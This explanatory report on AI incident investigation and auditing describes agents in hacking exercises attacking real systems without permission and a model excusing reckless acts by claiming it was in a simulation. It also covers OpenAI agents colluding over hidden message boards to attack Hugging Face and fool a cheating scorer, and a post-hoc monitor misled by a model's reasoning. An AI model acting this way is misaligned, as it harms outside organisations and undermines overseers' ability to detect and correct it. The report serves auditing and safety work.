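Reruns of Opus 4.7 pointed to a different problem. The model had already recognised that its target was a real company, so further evidence of this made almost no difference. It continued to act against the company in 67% of reruns with the evidence and 69% without it. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading data rather than changing it. A firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 had assumed it had permission and had almost never questioned this, so a fix that only taught models to recognise the real internet would not have helped.

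The reruns also undermined the most hopeful finding in the July report. When researchers restarted the internal research model from the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the chances are not independent, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Either way, the single original run made the model look much more careful than it was.

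Reruns have their own weaknesses. An edited transcript may look odd to the model, and the harmful actions already in it may encourage further ones. Changing the text can also affect the model in unintended ways. When the researchers started the internal model's reasoning with a neutral sentence, its rate of stopping rose from 5.5% to 14%, so it is best to measure an edit's effect against both a neutral edit and the untouched record. A sentence stating that the situation was real raised the rate to 100%, an increase far too large to be explained by the unintended effects of editing.

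### Causes, missed warnings and a gullible monitor

Anthropic found no single root cause, but it found several factors that probably contributed. It believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the machines had been isolated from the internet as intended. None of the instructions specified which systems the models were allowed to attack, and nobody was watching the runs live.

In addition, the models had no good way to give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but the command did not work. It tried to give up seven more times. A working way to quit without penalty is an unusually easy safeguard to add, and when researchers gave one to the internal research model, it quit in every rerun that started from the point where its target shut down.

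The reason Mythos 5 behaved so badly is less clear. Anthropic found mild biased reasoning in roughly 2–4% of training episodes for several recent models, but it did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training was not consistently rewarding it. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying it was in a simulation. It was correct that these episodes were simulations, and it may have learned to assume it was in one whenever it was unsure.

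A decision before release probably contributed too. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks and was rewarded only for accepting failure. The company released the other version because staff found it much more usable. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now calls leaving out the practice tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these tasks scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is decent evidence that such training helps, but it doesn't show that leaving it out was the main cause.

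Pre-release auditing did not reveal a problem this severe. Anthropic had never tested with a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

One of Anthropic's monitors would also have missed the worst case. This monitor checks transcripts after the event for sabotage and extreme recklessness. When Anthropic ran it on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the model's written argument that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

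Monitors should still read a model's reasoning. The same monitor caught the internal research model's incident, probably only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. An auditor can run such a monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate anything that either version flags. The weakness could also have affected the search of 481 million transcripts, because Claude reviewed the flagged ones, but that search did find the Mythos 5 case.

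Anthropic says its newer live monitors, which can halt a run, reliably catch these behaviours. It also paused some work, including outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, while it made changes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

### What outside investigators found at OpenAI

A company that investigates itself chooses the questions and has a stake in the answers. OpenAI gave access to three outsiders, who took no payment: Wijk and Cotra from METR, and Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

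OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way, so they looked for ways to cheat. They mistakenly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it.

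This account of the agents' motives relies heavily on their written reasoning, the kind of evidence that misled Anthropic in July. The reasoning is more convincing here because the agents' messages and several days of joint work fit the same account. But Wijk and colleagues could not test the account with reruns because they had no access to the main model.

The investigators were also limited by the data OpenAI gave them. The company first provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by looking for signs of the break-in. That sample can't show how many agents read the messages and declined to take part. OpenAI later added 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The visit was planned for two days but grew to six as the investigators returned to clarify and fill gaps in the data, according to METR (2026).

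The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. For a similar investigation, it would be safer to use a model from another developer and have people check a random sample of its conclusions.

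The investigation covered seven questions that OpenAI had agreed to. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI has disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July, when the period under review ended. In September it disclosed six more safety incidents. These disclosures suggest that the wider pattern deserves its own investigation.

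METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. METR gets transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff can share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published any findings from that investigation yet. Its October review of part of an Anthropic risk report is separate and much more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they used only the risk report and that Anthropic could veto publication.

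### Turning the incident into a test

Anthropic turned the incidents into three kinds of simulated test, which it now runs before each release. An AI auditor simulates the outside world and tries to draw out bad behaviour.

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm in a capture-the-flag exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% | 27% |
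| Attempt to leave the sandbox | 59% | 15% | 0% | 70% |
| Attack on a simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are newer than Mythos 5, and their lower rates are encouraging, but it is hard to tell what any of these rates mean for real use. Whenever a model did severe harm in the capture-the-flag test, it had first expressed the belief, correct this time, that the systems or the people it was dealing with were fake. The auditor was also pushing the models to misbehave, and nobody knows how often real users create similar conditions.

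Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the definitions of harm differ, but the gap between 21% and 82% suggests that the simulated rate poorly predicts behaviour elsewhere. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so an accidental connection can't fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour.

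Anthropic and AISI also disagree about why newer models behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives improved training and a greater ability to recognise tests as possible reasons. If newer models behave better because they recognise tests, some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

Another danger is that a developer will fix only the case that the test copies. Mythos 5 never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, so a company that had only that test would have given its worst-behaved model a perfect score. The test could catch bad behavior, since a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs. Similarly, Sonnet 4.6 did much better than Mythos 5 on the capture-the-flag test but worse on the sandbox test.

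Reruns of the original incidents show the same thing. Opus 5 always declined to continue from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but it almost always continued from the point where the internal research model had begun to attack its neighbours.

To avoid this, an auditor should describe the fault in general terms before writing the test. In this case, the fault might be that a model keeps going when every permitted route is closed and it has a convenient reason to think nobody will be hurt. The auditor can then vary the task, the tools and the reason. Anthropic did some of this by setting its sandbox test in ordinary software and data work, and it plans to add longer runs and groups of agents.

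The auditor should also confirm that the faulty model fails the new test, and keep some versions of the test away from the people who train the next model. Each version needs many runs, because a model that passes all 20 runs could still fail about one time in seven.

Evidence from real systems is still the best check on whether a fix has worked more widely. In September, Anthropic thought the faults were unlikely to appear in ordinary use, when nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of misbehaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe, with minimal real-world effects. But some came from its own everyday use of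 Claude, so milder forms of the problem may not be confined to hacking exercises.

Anthropic has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The change protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use, so Anthropic will depend more on monitoring to find the next failure of this kind.

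## Failures that deployment evidence misses

If a company's monitoring finds nothing, the system may be sound or the monitoring may have missed a fault. An auditor can judge how reassuring this result is by asking how likely the monitoring was to catch such a fault.

### What silence proves

Suppose an auditor thinks a system has a certain fault with probability $p$, and that the fault, if it exists, would have produced a report by now with probability $d$. If no report has arrived, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the fault:

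$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{no report}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a particular fault, and no report of it arrives. If such a fault has only a 20% chance of producing a report, the probability that the system has it falls to $0.4/0.9$, or about 44%, so the auditor has learned very little. If it has a 95% chance of producing a report, the probability falls to $0.025/0.525$, or about 5%.

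Auditors rarely know $d$, and a small doubt about it matters a lot. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the reporting channel works and would catch the fault 95% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is broken and would catch nothing. The overall chance that the fault would be reported is then 85.5%. If no report arrives, the probability of a fault is 13%, instead of the 5% it would be if the channel were known to work.

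Waiting longer helps only if each month brings a new chance of discovering the fault. If that chance were an independent 20% every month, a year without reports would reduce the probability that the fault exists from 50% to about 6%. But if nobody who might report the fault can see it, a year without reports is no evidence that it is absent.

Some reasons for a low $d$ are familiar. Users seldom report errors they enjoy, a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, some advice has no outcome to check it against, and a sample of ordinary size will probably miss a very rare fault. Deployment evidence also misses failures for several other reasons.

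### Silent failures

A *silent failure* triggers no alert, so people find it only through a later review or a complaint, if they find it at all. Software monitoring usually checks whether a service responds, how quickly, and how often it returns an error code. An AI system can pass all these checks while giving wrong answers, as Air Canada's chatbot did when it told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow.

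*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) collected 36 public incidents from court documents, regulators' files, company reports, academic papers and the press. In 19 of them (53%), no alert had fired.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 |
| Integration with other software, such as out-of-date search results | 10 | 4 |
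| Evaluation, such as a test that no longer reflects real use | 5 | 5 |
| Infrastructure, such as an overloaded server | 4 | 0 |
| Unannounced change in the model's behaviour | 4 | 2 |

The evaluation failures are silent by definition, because the measurement itself is broken. Excluding them, 14 of the remaining 31 failures (45%) are silent.

The sample is small and far from random. A failure that an alert catches within minutes rarely ends up in court, so the true share of silent failures could be lower. But a failure that nobody discovers can't enter the collection, so the share could also be higher. Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. A second engineer independently labelled 20 incidents, but only by type of failure. The collection includes the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, which involved ordinary accounting software, not AI. The figures are good evidence that serious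 failures often trigger no alert, but not a basis for estimating how often this happens across all AI systems.

A much larger set of records, from Microsoft, supports the same conclusion. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in the company's other cloud services. Engineers had often adapted the monitors from other kinds of service, and nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Users were often the ones who noticed poor or nonsensical model output.

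The data run from June 2020 to February 2024, and monitoring has probably improved since. They also leave out incidents that nobody noticed. Counting those would raise the share that monitors failed to report.

The best partial remedy is to check the content of outputs as well as the health of the service. Bajaj separates failures that an available check could have caught from those that no available signal would reveal, and most of the evaluation, integration and model-change failures in the collection were of the first kind. An airline can compare its chatbot's promises with its fare rules, and a law firm can look up every citation. When no such check exists, people have to read a random sample of outputs. More automated checks also mean more false alarms, which were already 11.0% of monitor-detected incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 3.8% elsewhere.

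### Delayed and diffuse harm

Reading individual outputs won't reveal the harm if each one looks reasonable and the harm appears only across thousands of people. One well-studied example is software that US hospitals and insurers use to select patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future health-care costs and treated high costs as a sign of need. In a 2019 study at a large teaching hospital, Obermeyer and colleagues found that one widely used product predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so anyone who checked its predictions against actual costs would have found little wrong.

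The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients whose scores were just high enough to qualify automatically for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Sidhu and colleagues write that developers may be unable to detect some diffuse effects themselves, leaving reports from the people affected as the only way to find them. In this case even those reports were unlikely, because a patient who never gets an invitation has no reason to suspect the software.

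A system can also increase a risk by too little to notice in any one person. Suppose it raises the risk of some bad outcome from 10% to 10.5%. Among a million users, it causes 5,000 extra cases, but these are mixed with 100,000 that would have happened anyway. Investigating a single case can't reveal whether the system caused it. A randomised comparison could detect the effect, but it would need about 58,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

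Delay makes harm harder to trace. If an effect takes three years to appear and the developer releases four versions a year, the harmful version will be twelve releases old by then. Rao and colleagues note that long-term tracking may require extra logging and longer observation. At a minimum, the developer needs a record of who used which version and a comparison group that continues without the system.

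But auditors don't always have to wait. Obermeyer and colleagues used existing records to compare the software's scores with illness rather than with the outcome it was built to predict. Auditors can do the same for any system that predicts a stand-in for what people care about.

### Errors that models share

People often check an AI model by having a second model grade its answers, taking a vote among several models, or substituting another model to see whether the results change. None of these checks can expose a mistake that all the models make.

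Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to show how much this matters. If two models wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \quad \text{where } s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, 1% of false claims get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, 3.7% get past both, so the second model misses 37% of the first one's errors instead of 10%.

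Researchers have measured shared errors in several settings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven AI products on 32 real patients' cases, most of which included X-rays or scans. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of one program and ran each version on a million inputs.

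| Result | If errors were unrelated | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer | 33% | 60% |
| A unanimous verdict from nine models is right | 99.99% | 90.9% |
| All seven products fail the same patient's case | About 6 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| At least two of the 48 programs fail on the same input | 115 per million | 429 per million |

Some cases are harder than others, which explains part of the excess. Sharma and colleagues deliberately chose cases with a feature likely to mislead an AI system. In Kohli's main test, however, differences in difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent judges. Some of Kohli's "errors" are also debatable, because an answer counted as right if most of 100 people had chosen it.

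The medical results are the most worrying for an auditor. On one hip X-ray, all seven products missed the second fracture, so a patient who asked all seven would have got the same wrong answer each time. Sharma and colleagues could recognise the mistake because they knew from the patient's records what had happened.

#### Why the errors match

Models can share a convention or a tempting shortcut. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines problems that a panel of four models unanimously got wrong. In one, all four stated the energy absorbed in forming a compound as an amount per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. That is arguably a fault in the question. In another, all four identified the right compound but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure.

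Ambiguous instructions can have the same effect. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or unclear parts of the program's specification. Their study repeats a 1986 experiment in which programs written by 27 people also failed together more often than chance would predict. Fixing an unclear specification may therefore help more than adding another model.

Choosing models from different companies offers limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using simple classifiers to estimate from each model's internal activity whether the model treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to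 8.9%. The share varied from 0.5% to 29% between pairs, so an auditor would do better to look for an accurate second model than for an unrelated one. However, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Correlations between pairs of models can also make a large group look safer than it is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), about twice the 2.3% expected from the pairwise correlations. With so few shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

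#### Voting, replacing and other remedies

Voting can still be useful. Ron and colleagues' programs failed on 387 inputs per million on average, and majority votes among three programs reduced this to 131. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). The results are compatible because Ron and colleagues compared the votes with the average program, not the best one. A vote removes mistakes that only one member makes, but it lets weaker models outvote a better one. On the legal questions, models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

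Replacing a model may not fix the errors it shares with other models. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined how commercial systems for recognising spoken commands, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text changed between 2020 and 2022. When a system improved, 27% of the cases it had previously got wrong were ones that both its rivals had also got wrong, but such cases made up only about 10% of its newly correct answers. These systems were much simpler than today's models, but the result is a good reason to test a replacement on the old model's known failures.

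Shared errors can also create diffuse harm that no single organisation sees. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every employer had picked at random. Some of them were probably poor candidates, whom good models should agree to reject. But if every employer rejected a strong applicant, none of them could tell from its own records.

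An auditor can find some shared errors without an answer key by asking two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Gorbett and colleagues found that this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models' written answers both accepted, depending on the dataset and method. The check misses errors where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. To find those, the auditor needs evidence that doesn't come from a language model, such as a measurement, a court record or the judgement of a person who hasn't seen the models' answers.

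### Behaviour that depends on the stakes

Suppose a bank's AI agent has handled a million refunds of under $100 without misusing one. By the rule of three, it probably misuses fewer than three in a million such refunds. The bank now wants to let it move $10 million between accounts. The agent has never made such a transfer, so its refund record puts no upper limit on how often it would misuse one.

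The argument for caution is that when the stakes are higher, an agent may also have more powerful tools, a more demanding goal and fewer permitted ways to reach it. Its good behaviour without those pressures is weak evidence of how it will behave under them. For instance, Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal how badly Claude Mythos 5 would behave in a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution.

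Those who put more trust in ordinary use can reply that the same model handles both small and large tasks, so its habits should appear in both. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic found mildly biased reasoning in training and, later, minor misbehaviour in its everyday use of Claude, so an auditor who took small lapses seriously would have had some warning.

Both sides have a point, as a numerical example shows. Suppose an auditor thinks there is an 80% chance that the bank's agent is reliable, a 10% chance that it is careless everywhere, and a 10% chance that it misbehaves only when the stakes are high. If the agent were careless everywhere, there is a 95% chance that this would have shown up in the refunds.

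| | Before the refunds | After a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 80% | 88.4% |
| Careless everywhere | 10% | 0.6% |
| Misbehaves only at high stakes | 10% | 11.0% |

The clean record nearly rules out general carelessness and cuts the total probability of a problem from 20% to about 12%. But it slightly raises the probability of a problem that appears only at high stakes, because a system with that problem would be just as likely to have a clean record as a reliable one. Bad behaviour in small matters is therefore much stronger evidence than good behaviour. Rao and colleagues also cite concerns that a system might behave better when it detects monitoring, which would make a clean record even weaker evidence.

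The bank can reduce the gap by raising the limit in steps, from $100 to $1,000 and so on, and counting exposure separately at each level. A failure rate that rises with the amount is a reason to stop well before $10 million. If the rate stays flat, the bank has some evidence about the next step but little about a much larger one. The bank can also run simulated transfers under pressure, although the agent may recognise them as tests.

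### Failures that must never happen

Some failures would be so severe that nobody could accept even one as a way of learning about them. A disastrous failure of an AI system that helps run a national power grid might be an example. If the acceptable chance of such a failure is one in 10,000 per year, the rule of three implies that operators would need about 30,000 years without one to show that the system meets that limit. Ten years without one would rule out only rates above about 0.3 per year.

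Near misses provide more data. Suppose three safeguards stand between a dangerous action and a disaster, and each fails independently once in 100 times. Out of a million dangerous actions, about one would get past all three, and about 300 would get past two and be stopped by the remaining one. Operators who record those 300 can find the weak safeguards long before a disaster. But somebody has to look for near misses even when no harm has occurred. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries do this routinely.

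Near misses can still make a system look safer than it is if one cause can disable all three safeguards together. Suppose such a cause arises once in every 10,000 dangerous actions. It would lead to about 100 disasters per million dangerous actions, a hundred times the original figure. The number of near misses would stay at about 300, so operators who had seen only those would not detect the extra danger.

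Testing has to cover the failures that deployment evidence misses. Testers can list what the safeguards share, such as a power supply, a set of instructions or an AI model, and then make that shared part fail in a simulation. Using similar models for the agent and its monitor is an obvious risk. One of Anthropic's monitors accepted Mythos 5's mistaken argument that everything was simulated. Power grid operators would want to find such a weakness in a rehearsal, with the system disconnected from the grid.
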